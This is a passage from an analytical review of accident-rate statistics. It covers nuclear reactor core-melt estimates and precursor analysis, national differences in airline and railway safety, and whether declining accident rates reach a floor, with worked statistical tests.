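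The estimated accident rate also depends on when the count stops. Rose and Sweeting's count ends in 2011, just after an accident. By the end of 2021, the world had accumulated more than 19,000 reactor-years and there had been no further core melt, which lowers their estimate to about one core melt per 4,750 reactor-years. But at the old rate, the chance of no core melt in those ten years was about 32%, so the lower estimate doesn't show that reactors became safer after Fukushima.

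### Calculated and observed risk

The record contradicts the calculations for older reactors if Chapelcross, one of the smaller accidents, is counted, but not if only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are. With those three accidents, the rate to the end of 2021 is about 1 in 6,300 reactor-years, and the uncertainty interval extends down to 1 in 30,700, which just includes Ayoub and colleagues' figure of 1 in 26,000. With Chapelcross added, the interval extends down only to 1 in 17,400 and excludes their figure.

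The first large PSA, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, estimated a rate of 1 in 20,000. Rose and Sweeting's observed rate is more than five times as high, though their interval runs from 1.5 to 14 times. The NRC said in 1978 that it did not consider the 1975 study's overall risk figures reliable.

Analysts also commonly assume that one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large release of radioactivity. In Raju's list, three of six did, if Fukushima counts once. If the true rate were one in ten, the chance of three or more would be under 2%. But one of the three is Three Mile Island, and without it the result would not be surprising.

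Makers of newer reactors calculate much lower frequencies. Raju quotes 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and finds practically no chance that such figures are right, even if safety has improved exponentially with experience. But this test assumes that the accident rate has fallen at most 50-fold since the early power reactors. The makers' figures are more than 500 times lower than the observed average, so the assumption alone nearly rules them out. The record shows that past reactors were nowhere near that safe, but it can't show whether new designs are, since at 1 in 1.4 million a fleet of 440 reactors would average one core-damage accident every 3,200 years.

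*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that PSA specialists consider it unfair to judge their assessments by accidents of every kind, because most assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. This is a good defence of the method, and it explains why assessments missed Fukushima, where a tsunami caused the accident. But a government that wants to know how often to expect a disaster needs a figure that includes accidents caused by tsunamis. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2024) responds to PSA's difficulty in predicting past accidents by estimating the chance of core damage from the loss of power and cooling. It also argues that the financial and political consequences of core damage should count.

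### Whether operators learned from experience

Four core melts are too few to reveal a trend, so Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in less severe events. They found none in 16 events from a list by *The Guardian*, but a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool showed a decline from 0.010 events per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

This decline is slow. Experience grew more than 150-fold over those years, so if the decline followed a power law, each doubling of experience reduced the rate by only about 12%. The slope, about 0.18, is well below the 0.3 that NIST associates with an inexperienced team. The rate halved about every 36 years, compared with every 28 years for large dams.

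The *Guardian* list shows no learning, but this is weak evidence that the accident rate didn't fall. With so few events, the data are compatible with anything from a sixfold fall to an almost fourfold rise. Rose and Sweeting say the results support the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that people can't operate reactors without major accidents. The results fit that theory, but they also fit a fairly rapid improvement in safety.

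Sovacool's list includes 54 events in the United States, compared with about 15 if American reactors had the same event rate as reactors in other countries. American reactors may have had more trouble, or American journalists and regulators may have reported more of it. If reporting explains the difference, part of the apparent decline in the event rate could come from the growing share of reactors in countries where less trouble becomes public.

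### Costly events and heavy-tailed losses

Wheatley and colleagues enlarged Sovacool's list, eventually to 216 events, and ranked the events by cost. The cost includes damaged property, clean-up, evacuation, lost production and fines, plus $6 million for each death. To measure the trend, they counted the events each year that cost at least $20 million and divided that count by the number of reactors in operation.

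This rate fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly level. The 2015 draft puts the current rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor-year. The final version, by Wheatley and colleagues (2017), puts it at about 0.003, or slightly more than one event a year worldwide. Separate curves for the periods before and after Chernobyl fit the data better than a single smooth decline.

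Only about 35 events occurred from 1990 to 2014, when the observed rate was level. If the underlying rate had been falling by 4% a year, a standard test would more likely than not have missed it, though it would probably have detected a decline as fast as aviation's 7.4% a year. The data are therefore good evidence that nuclear power did not improve as fast as aviation after 1990, but poor evidence that it stopped improving.

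Cost is also an awkward measure of danger. A 1995 sodium leak at Tsuruga in Japan harmed nobody, yet *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) ranks it as the third costliest event, at $15.5 billion, above Three Mile Island at $11 billion. Cost estimates can also change greatly. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, March 2016) valued Chernobyl at about $32 billion, but by September the figure was $259 billion. The database also includes events at mines, fuel factories and other sites, but the rate divides all events by the number of reactors.

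Even so, a few disasters clearly account for most of the harm. Hakner gives a combined cost of $425 billion for Chernobyl and Fukushima, five times the total for all the other events. Wheatley and colleagues describe the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x million dollars, given that it costs at least 20, is

P = (20 / x)^0.55

By this formula, 12% of such events cost more than $1 billion and 3% more than $10 billion. An event ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of costs adds nearly three times as much to the expected total as the range below it. With no upper limit on cost, the average is infinite. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its rare extremes carry this much weight.

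The cost of a single nuclear accident must have an upper limit, but nobody knows what it is. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion a year if one could cost ten times as much. A simple average of past losses would be misleading in either case, because it would look low for decades and then jump after a severe accident.

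They also argue that the very largest accidents are "dragon-kings", too large even for the heavy-tailed curve that fits the others. This would suggest that an accident can run out of control once it passes a certain size. The evidence is weak because it rests mainly on four of 15 radiation releases. Those four include the explosion of a waste tank at a Soviet weapons plant and Three Mile Island, which released mostly gases that did little harm.

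The final version gives a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. This estimate does not account for any improvements the industry has made in response to Fukushima. The 2016 summary puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50%.

### Precursors and performance indicators

Precursors are far more common than accidents, and analysts can score each one by how close it came to core damage. They enter the failures that happened into a PSA model and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. A thousand events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage then count as one expected accident.

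Ayoub and colleagues give the example of a cooling pump that is out of service for a month. During that month, core damage frequency rises from 3.9 to 7.4 per 100,000 reactor-years, which adds about 3 in a million to the chance of core damage. If grid power is lost while one of two diesel generators is broken, the chance of core damage is much higher, at about 1 in 770.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classes a fault as a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million. It classes an event as important at 1 in 10,000 and as significant at 1 in 1,000. On this scale, the broken pump is an ordinary precursor and the loss of power is a significant one.

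The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors at American plants in 2015–2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. An earlier NRC report had counted 138 in a decade. But within the latest decade, neither the number of precursors nor their combined risk shows a significant trend. Two events, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. Precursors involving diesel generators have become more common, with 16 in three years, equal to the record from 1990–92.

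Precursor analysis misses whatever the PSA models omit, because its scores come from those models. It also helps only if people act on its findings. In December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. This was a clear warning, more than eleven years before Fukushima, that a single flood could cause several pieces of safety equipment to fail together.

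In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) used a large worldwide database of precursors and attributed 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, which originate outside the system. They calculate that designing new reactors around these factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years across the world fleet. That would be a great improvement, but the forecast is for reactors designed this way, and most of today's reactors are older designs.

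Operators also track more routine measures, such as unplanned shutdowns. In the US data that Ayoub and colleagues use, ordinary disturbances of the kind that shut down a reactor happen about 0.7 times per reactor-year. WANO, the operators' association, was tracking about 60 indicators at more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025, according to NucNet. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 American reactors in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five in the second. With so many reactors in the top category, the ratings do little to identify which reactor is closest to an accident.

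### Whether fewer small events mean fewer disasters

American plants sent the NRC more than 6,600 reports of unexpected events in 1990–92, about 2,200 a year, according to a source that Rose and Sweeting quote. In 2024 they sent 165. Part of that 13-fold drop comes from changes in the reporting rules and a smaller fleet. Precursors, which are more serious, fell by only about half between the two decades the NRC counted, and their combined risk has not measurably fallen in the past ten years. Improvement seems to be smaller for events that more closely resemble a real accident.

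Wheatley and colleagues found a similar pattern in costs. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of events above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, while the most extreme losses became larger. They suggest that better control prevented moderate accidents but left extreme ones possible. They acknowledge that the industry may instead have begun to report more small events, which would lower the median without making anything safer. The increase in extreme losses depends mostly on Chernobyl and Fukushima, and two accidents are too few to show that preventing smaller accidents makes large ones more likely.

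Fewer small events mean fewer disasters when the same faults cause both. A plant that maintains its backup generators better will have fewer failed tests and be less likely to lose all power when the grid fails. But better maintenance does not protect the generators from a tsunami. Some dangerous faults also develop without affecting the routine measures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than 1 cm thick to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC later classed the damage as a significant precursor, but the plant's performance indicators had been good until workers found the hole.

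## Why the same technology is safer in some places than in others

Airlines around the world buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, but some have far more accidents than others. According to IATA, airlines based in Africa averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–25, about 50 times the average of 0.18 for airlines based in North Asia, mostly China. In Airbus's figures, the fatal accident rates of third- and fourth-generation jets differ only about 3.5-fold. Who flies an aircraft and where seems to matter much more than how modern it is.

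Africa's accident rate fell from 12.13 in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025. That is a drop from 11 accidents to 7, which could easily be chance.

### Barnett's country groups

Barnett divides the world into the traditional rich countries, "advancing" countries such as Brazil, India and Turkey, and all other countries. The table combines figures from Barnett's *How Safe Is It To Fly?* and from MIT. The world figure in the third column and the figure for other countries in the last column are calculated from those figures.

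| Risk of death | Per flight, 2000–07 | Per flight, 2008–15 | Per boarding, 2008–15 | Per boarding, 2018–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 80 million |
| Advancing | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 80 million |
| Other | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| World | 1 in 3.0 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 5.3 million | 1 in 13.7 million |

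The groups in the last column are slightly different. Barnett found that China and eastern Europe had much better records in 2008–17 than their original groups, and moved them into the safest group.

Few air travellers face a risk close to the world average. *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (Barnett, 2010) compares that average to the centre of mass of a doughnut, which lies in the hole. The average can also hide progress. Between 2000–07 and 2008–15, rich countries and advancing countries each more than halved their risk per flight, but the world average fell by only 14%.

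A falling world average doesn't show that the best airlines are still improving, because most of the risk is in the poorest group of countries. In Barnett's *World Airline Safety* (2015), which covers 2008–14, airlines from that group made 28 million of the world's 208 million flights but had 44.1 of the 58.4 full losses (crashes weighted by the share of passengers killed). Halving that group's risk, with no change elsewhere, would have cut the world's risk by 38%, while eliminating fatal accidents among the rich countries' airlines would have cut it by 9%.

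The average can also rise when no airline has become more dangerous. The poorest group had 1.58 full losses per million flights, and the other two groups together had 0.08. If the poorest group's share of flights grew from 13% to 20%, the world rate would be

0.20 × 1.58 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.38 per million flights

compared with 0.28 before, an increase of about 35%.

### Audited and unaudited airlines

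IATA runs a safety audit called IOSA, which checks airlines against 916 standards. In 2025, airlines on its registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and the rest had 2.55. Those rates imply about 30 accidents among audited airlines and 21 among the others, enough that the gap between the rates is too large to be luck. IATA (2023) reports a similar gap for the years since 2005, with rates of 1.40 and 3.49.

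IATA (2026) states that the audit "is demonstrated to improve safety performance". These figures can't demonstrate that, because safe airlines may be more willing to undergo an audit. In 2006, IATA made the audit a condition of membership. According to IATA (2009), nine airlines lost their membership for missing the deadlines and eight more resigned. If those 17 were less safe than average, their departure lowered the members' accident rate, even if the audit changed nothing at the airlines that stayed.

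The type of aircraft could matter even more. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025 and jets had 1.03. If unaudited airlines had made every turboprop flight, these two rates alone would give about 1.0 for audited airlines and 2.4 for the others, almost exactly the observed gap. Many audited airlines do fly turboprops, so the true effect must be smaller, but the raw comparison is still weak evidence that audits reduce accidents. Following the same airlines before and after their first audit would be a much better test.

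The gap also varies from year to year. It was fourfold in 2022, but the counts in IATA (2025) imply it was less than twofold in 2024. A lower accident rate doesn't always mean a lower fatality risk. In 2024, IATA's members had a slightly higher fatality risk than the industry as a whole, at 0.08 against 0.06 per million flights, though their five-year average was much lower than the industry's, at 0.03 against 0.12.

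### Testing the explanations

Aircraft type explains only a small part of the gap between African airlines' accident rate and the world's. African airlines use turboprops for about 37% of their flights, compared with under 10% worldwide. If they had the world's average accident rate for each type of aircraft, their overall rate in 2021–25 would have been about 2.0 per million flights, compared with their actual rate of 9.37 and the world's 1.27. Older aircraft within each type may explain some of the remaining gap.

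The causes of accidents also suggest that equipment is only part of the problem. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) classifies each fatal accident in 1990–2011 by what started it. Equipment failure started 35% of the accidents in Africa and 26% in western Europe, while pilot error started 29% in Africa and 44% in western Europe. Pilot error was still probably more than ten times as common in Africa, because African airlines' death rate on scheduled international flights was about 19 times that of western European airlines.

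Pilot error set off 83% of fatal accidents involving small commercial aircraft in Alaska, compared with 64% elsewhere in the United States. Mountains, bad weather and unpaved runways presumably make a pilot's mistakes more likely to be fatal.

Barnett tested this more directly by comparing airlines on flights between cities in rich countries and cities elsewhere in 2000–15. The death risk per flight was 1 in 2 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 2.5 million on other airlines. The rich-country airlines lost their whole safety advantage on these routes, so part of the danger seems to come from the route itself. The comparison may be misleading, though, because poorer countries probably send their best airlines abroad, and because the few crashes include Air France's in 2009, which happened over the open Atlantic.

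Stricter rules probably made US commuter airlines safer. In 1997, regulators applied the large airlines' rules on training and rest to commuter airlines flying aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. Fatal accidents on scheduled flights under the old rules then dropped from 3.5 a year to 0.8. Most of those flights had moved into the large airlines' category, so the drop alone proves little. But Oster and colleagues found no detectable rise in accident rates in that category, where scheduled airlines had only 26 fatal accidents in 22 years. Two or three more a year would have been obvious. Fatal accidents on charter flights, which stayed under the old rules, fell by 45%, so some improvement would have come anyway.

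Good safety rules also have to be enforced. National regulators score an average of 69% in ICAO audits. They are weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

*Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) finds that countries with many road deaths also tend to have many deaths at work and less safe airlines, as we would expect if weak institutions made all three more likely. Corruption and education each help predict all three. Both are also correlated with wealth and many other factors, so the study can't show what a country should change first.

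**Culture.** In 2000–07, flights in advancing countries were five to seven times as dangerous as those in rich ones, depending on the version of the data. Barnett wondered whether culture was a cause, for instance because junior pilots were reluctant to challenge a captain, but largely withdrew the idea in *Moving Up* (2013). By 2008–12 the risk per boarding was nearly equal, at 1 in 16 million against 1 in 18 million, and national cultures don't change that fast. The catching-up was partly luck, since the gap was wide again over the full decade 2008–17, but it disappeared in 2018–22.

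Many airlines that have crashes never report how many passengers they carry. Oster and colleagues calculate 0.20 deaths per million passengers on domestic flights in Africa, compared with 0.32 for all countries outside the United States, but the African figure includes only 3% of the deaths. Adding the other 97% without adding any passengers would raise the African rate to nearly 7, so the true rate could be almost anywhere in between.

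### Which airlines learn from which accidents

Airlines in the same country can differ in safety almost as much as airlines in different ones. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers 310 American airlines and their 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents from 1983 to 1997. The largest airlines had 1.18 of these events per 100,000 departures, and the smallest had 8.78.

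Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether an airline learns more when its accidents have similar causes or varied ones. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and compared how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years with its later event rate. Airlines with more varied causes had lower event rates. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.1.

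An airline executive described two accidents that happened within a year of each other. In the first, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the second, mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. If both had been pilot errors, the airline might have blamed the pilots. Because the accidents looked so different, it searched for something they had in common, and found that everyone was hurrying to keep flights on time.

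The airlines that learned from the variety of their own accidents were mainly specialists, which fly few types of aircraft. Large generalist airlines did not learn this way, but their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. They have departments that study other airlines' accidents, and regulators may watch them more closely. Repeating the same mistake helped an airline avoid it later only when the accidents had a single cause.

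Variety is hard to separate from quantity in these data, because airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones (a correlation of 0.82). If the result is right, though, missing accident reports do more harm. According to IATA, African countries completed only 19% of the accident reports they owed for 2019–23, so airlines there can learn less from each other's accidents.

### Railways and coal mines

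European railways also differ widely. In Eurostat's figures for 2024, Hungary had 5.8 deaths per thousand kilometres of track and neighbouring Austria had 1 or fewer. Austrian lines are busier, so the gap per train-kilometre would be wider. But most of the dead are trespassers and level-crossing users, so the difference reflects fences, crossings and how people behave near the tracks much more than the trains. Figures for a single year can also be misleading. Spain had 1 death or fewer per thousand kilometres in 2024, but an accident like the one at Adamuz in January 2026 would have more than doubled its rate.

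China's once notoriously dangerous coal mines are now, by official figures, about as safe per worker as American ones. Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output* reports an average of 7,619 deaths a year in 1996–2000 and 931 in 2014. World Coal's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low* puts the workforce at about 5.8 million, which gives 16 deaths per 100,000 workers for 2014. The American rate averaged 21 in 2006–15 and 14 in the decade after. China's death rate per tonne of coal would be far higher than America's, because an American miner produces much more coal.

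The number of deaths in Chinese mines halved about every five years, roughly as fast as the American death rate fell in the 1970s. This was partly because many dangerous small mines closed, as they had in America. China closed more than 9,000 in the years after 2006, according to Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting*.

Mine owners have reasons to hide deaths, so the official count may be too low. If the true number for 2014 were twice the official count, the rate would be 32, still below the American rate of 37 in 1986–95. More recent progress is harder to judge. Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025) gives a 6.1% fall in deaths across all mining, but we can't calculate a rate from that without the totals. In May 2026, an accident at the Liushenyu mine killed 82 people, according to Reuters' *China's June coal output falls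 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026).

### Why the best record is partly luck

To judge how safe a technology can become, it is natural to look at the best operator instead of the average. For airlines, that might be the United States. Barnett estimates that the risk on US airlines fell from 1 in 2.2 million boardings in 1994–96 to 1 in 127 million in 2007–15, a 58-fold improvement, when the US regulator had hoped for a fivefold one.

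Both ends of that comparison involve luck. In the mid-1990s, the risk per flight on US airlines was unusually high, about twice the rich countries' average for the decade. In 2007–15, nearly all the deaths came from one crash, near Buffalo in 2009. From 2016 to 2024, excluding small commuter planes, two passengers died in roughly 7 billion boardings. At the end of 2024, an analyst would have calculated a risk of less than 1 in 3 billion per boarding. A month later, the collision near Washington killed 64 people on a US airliner, 60 of them passengers. For 2016–25 as a whole, the risk was around 1 in 130 million, about the same as in 2007–15.

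Choosing the best of many records makes the problem worse. Suppose ten countries have equally safe airlines, each averaging one fatal crash per decade. Each has a 37% chance of a decade without a crash, so three or four will probably have perfect records, and two or three will have two or more crashes. People would look for what the countries with perfect records did right, but in the next decade those countries would average one crash each, like the rest. Barnett found that the actual differences among rich countries in 2008–17 were no larger than chance would produce.

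Malaysia's airlines had no passenger deaths in 2000–07 and then two disasters in 2014. Barnett asks whether anyone at the start of 2008 would seriously have put Malaysia's risk at zero rather than at the advancing countries' average of 1 in 2 million per flight. Over 2000–14, Malaysia's record did not differ significantly from the group's. The group's average was the better forecast in 2008 and would also have been a fairer judgement of Malaysia after 2014.

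## Testing whether a decline has reached a floor

The death rate in American coal mines barely moved for two decades, then fell by about two-thirds between 1968 and 1976. Those two decades were a plateau, a stretch of years without measurable progress. A plateau looks the same as a floor while it lasts, so an analyst needs either a very long record or a good theory of why progress should stop to tell them apart.

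### Amalberti's limit of one in ten million

René Amalberti, a French doctor and psychologist who worked on pilots' errors for the European aviation authorities, proposed the most precise theory of a floor in 2001. He argued that transport systems stop getting safer once the chance of a disaster reaches about 1 in 10 million per flight, journey or other event. Until then, each kind of accident becomes rarer as investigators find its cause and regulators write a rule to prevent it. Near the limit, accidents are so few and so different that studying one does little to prevent the next.

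Safety departments keep adding rules anyway, and these can start to do harm. Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, describes the last remaining accidents as "largely provoked by the system itself". People who follow procedures all day seldom have to make hard decisions, so they are out of practice when something happens that no procedure covers. The crew who stalled an Air France A330 in 2009, after its computers turned off stall protection, fit this description fairly well.

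Amalberti (2013), in *Navigating Safety*, places the limit late in a technology's life, when progress slows and the public tolerates fewer accidents. Spending then tends to go to the accidents that get the most publicity. After a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel killed 39 people in 1999, France spent about €50 million on a few Alpine tunnels. That was more than the state spent on road safety over the same period, though more than 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads. Eventually a different technology replaces the old one, as aeroplanes replaced airships, so the accident rate for the same job can fall below the old technology's floor.

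The evidence that rules do harm is mixed. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing in which fewer reported incidents went with a higher death rate (correlation −0.82). It also cites the Macondo oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 people in 2010 after six years with supposedly no injuries. Under-reporting could explain both cases, because a firm that punishes employees for reporting problems will record few incidents and fix few dangers, however many rules it has.

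Blood transfusion is a clearer example of a safety rule that also creates a risk. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) reports that stricter rules cut the risk of catching HIV or hepatitis from donated blood tenfold. The same rules excluded many donors, so there may be too little blood for a patient who is bleeding to death. The rules may still have saved lives overall, but each further restriction would exclude more donors and prevent fewer infections than the one before.

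### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that reactors are one of several kinds of system that are bound to have serious accidents. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. In Perrow's view, adding more safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

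Researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seemed to avoid such accidents despite being complex and fast-moving. They credited the staff's habits of looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations and letting whoever knew most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank. This explanation became known as high-reliability theory. Its main weakness is that the researchers chose organisations with good records, and some good records are partly luck.

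Perrow's theory of normal accidents is hard to test because it doesn't predict an accident rate. "Normal" means that accidents result from the way a system is built, regardless of how often they happen. The claim that accidents will always be possible also doesn't imply that their rate has a floor, since a rate that halves every decade keeps falling without ever reaching zero.

Perrow lists aircraft among complex, tightly coupled systems. Fly-by-wire made them more complex, yet fly-by-wire jets have the lowest fatal accident rate of any generation. If complexity sets a floor for airliners, it must be no higher than the rate those jets have reached. Nuclear power fits Perrow's theory better, because its rate of costly events has been roughly level since about 1990.

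### Whether airlines have reached the limit

Whether a system has reached the limit of 1 in 10 million depends on what counts as an event. Based on four accidents up to 2021, reactors have an estimated one core melt per 4,750 reactor-years, which is far above the limit if the event is a year of operation. The same rate is 1 in 42 million per hour of operation, which is well below it. Amalberti's own figure has also varied. A chart in *Patient Safety, Present and Future* (Amalberti, 2016) carries the words "No system beyond this point" on a scale that ends at 1 in a million.

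Flights or boardings are the natural unit for measuring airline risk, and Barnett sees no floor in the risk of death per boarding. That risk has fallen about fivefold since around the time of Amalberti's 2001 article, and the decade of fastest improvement came after the article.

IATA's fatality risk is better evidence for a limit. The world average may have stalled near 1 in 10 million flights, though many airlines are already safer than that. The five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–16 to 0.12 in 2015–19 and has stayed close to that since. This is about 1 in 8 million, which is near Amalberti's figure. But in 2021–25 the average for IATA members was only 0.03, or 1 in 33 million, over roughly 125 million flights. If their risk were 1 in 10 million, we would expect the equivalent of about 12 crashes that killed everyone on board, and the chance of seeing only about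 4, as they did, would be around 1 in 100.

IATA's rate for accidents of all kinds also looks flat, at 1.31 per million flights over 2016–25 and 1.27 over 2021–25. But IATA (2026) reports that between 2012–16 and 2021–25 it fell from 1.97 to 1.27, almost as much as the fatal accident rate, which fell by more than a third. When the same years are compared, then, the figures don't show that minor accidents have reached a floor while fatal ones keep getting rarer.

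Nearly all of that fall came early, and the all-accident rate has been level since about 2017. It was 7% lower in 2021–25 than in 2016–20, whereas a decline of 5% a year would have made it 23% lower. With nearly 500 accidents in the two periods, the difference between 7% and 23% is slightly too large to be due to chance. The fatal accident rate may have levelled off too, but IATA's rounded averages are compatible with anything from no change between the periods to a fall of about a fifth.

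Inflation explains part of the plateau in the all-accident rate, because a repair that would have cost $750,000 in 2016 now exceeds IATA's fixed damage threshold. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, aircraft running off runways and damage on the ground, so a steady all-accident rate is weak evidence about the risk of being killed.

### Norway's railways

*Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) examines whether Norway's railways had become too safe to improve further. Only two passengers died on them between 2002 and 2011. Elvik and Voll fitted an exponential decline, as Evans had done for British trains. From 1962 to 2011, accidents of all kinds per train-kilometre fell by 3.5% a year, or more than 80% in total. Fatal collisions, derailments and impacts with fixed objects fell by 4.4% a year, but there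 were only 23 of them, so the true rate of decline could be from about 1% to 8%.

This result shows a decline, but it can't show a floor, because an exponential curve keeps falling towards zero. Elvik and Voll's yearly counts allow a simple test for one. If the rate had been approaching a floor, it should have fallen more slowly in the later years.

| Period | Accidents per million train-km |
|---|---|
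| 1962–66 | 4.3 |
| 1967–71 | 3.9 |
| 1972–76 | 2.9 |
| 1977–81 | 2.5 |
| 1982–86 | 2.2 |
| 1987–91 | 2.6 |
| 1992–96 | 1.5 |
| 1997–2001 | 1.3 |
| 2002–06 | 1.0 |
| 2007–11 | 0.4 |

The rate fell by 83% in the twenty years after 1991, but an analyst that year could reasonably have concluded that it had reached a floor at about 2.4. There had been no overall progress for fifteen years, and bad luck can't explain the plateau because those years included about 1,200 accidents. Elvik and Voll could not explain why collisions and derailments had peaked in 1987–91.

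Fatal train accidents are too rare for the same test. There were 16 in the first 25 years and 7 in the next 25. These counts are consistent with either a steady decline or one that had stopped.

Norway's railways also collect reports of minor incidents, and the number of reports rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The increase could reflect more danger, more alert staff or a greater willingness to report. Elvik and Voll could not determine which, though accidents did not rise with the reports.

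Some of the side effects that Amalberti predicted did appear. One driver admitted to sometimes letting the automatic train control do the stopping. In 2010, a set of empty wagons rolled out of the Alnabru yard in Oslo because nobody had applied the parking brake. A rule required it, but the staff had never heard of it, and the yard had gone nearly forty years without a serious accident. In 1993, a driver set off with the parking brake on, stopped, and climbed down to release it. The locomotive then rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people. The parking brake and the train control each created a new way for things to go wrong, but the accident rate kept falling while both were in use.

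### How much data a test needs

Suppose a system has run n times without failing, and its true chance of failure is p each time. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/n

To show that the risk of a fatal accident was below 1 in 100 million per flight, the world's airlines would have to make 300 million flights without one, which would take nearly eight years at present traffic. Britain's railways went more than twelve years without a fatal train accident. If each year counts as one trial, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 3/12, so that record was compatible with an average of one fatal accident every four years. Three fatal accidents followed between 2020 and 2026.

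The bound depends on which events are counted as trials. Norwegian trains passed signals at danger about 700 times a year in 2006–11, and no such event had led to a collision since 2000. If earlier years were similar, there were about 7,700 events in eleven years, which gives a bound of 1 in 2,600 per event. But in most of these cases the signal was faulty and the track ahead was clear. Drivers passed a signal that was correctly red only about 90 times a year, which gives about 1,000 real trials and a bound of 1 in 330. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this kind of inference also assumes that neither the system nor its use has changed. Strictly speaking, then, a self-driving car's earlier record no longer applies once its software changes.

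Detecting a change in a low rate is harder still. Suppose the world's airlines have seven fatal accidents in a year, traffic stays constant and the risk falls by 5% a year. The expected number of accidents is 31.7 in the first five years and 19.0 in the five-year period that starts ten years after the first. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two numbers:

(31.7 − 19.0) / √(31.7 + 19.0) ≈ 1.8

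Statisticians usually want a difference of about 2 standard errors before they rule out chance. An analyst with fifteen years of data would therefore have less than a 50% chance of detecting a decline that had cut the risk by 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the analyst would need the two periods to start about 17 years apart.

Comparing two consecutive five-year periods could easily mislead an analyst about whether the risk has stopped falling. Even if flying were getting 5% safer every year, the second period would have at least as many accidents as the first almost one time in five, which could look like a plateau. If the risk had stopped falling altogether, the second period would still have at least 20% fewer accidents about one time in five, and the industry would probably report this as progress.

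Larger numbers of deaths don't always make it clear whether a rate has stopped falling. Britain has more than 100 workplace deaths a year, yet HSE changed its mind about whether the rate was flat.

An accident record can only show that any floor must be below the lowest rate reliably measured, so it can't rule out a floor altogether. Airline accident rates have already fallen below the minimum that Duffey and Saull built into their learning curve, but there could be another floor just below today's rate.

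### Three reasons a rate levels off

When an accident rate really has stopped falling, the cause may be a physical limit, a decision that more safety would cost too much, or a lack of information about what to fix. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| If the cause is | Known remedies not in use | The best and the average operators | What would restart the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
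| A physical limit | None that would help much | End up at the same rate | A different technology |
| Cost | Several, judged too expensive | Differ with wealth and law | A disaster, a new law or cheaper equipment |
| Lack of information | Few, because nobody knows what will fail next | Differ with size and shared data | Better investigations and pooled records |

Cost is the best-supported explanation for a floor, and the evidence includes the plateau in American coal mining. Amalberti and colleagues found that most industries stop improving well before they are as safe as aviation, mainly because of "a conscious tradeoff" between safety, performance and the way a profession likes to work. They put the risk of a fatal error at nearly 1 in 10,000 for surgery but close to 1 in a million for anaesthesia in healthy patients. Patients still choose their surgeon by name, but anaesthetists have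 standardised their work so thoroughly that patients don't mind which one they get.

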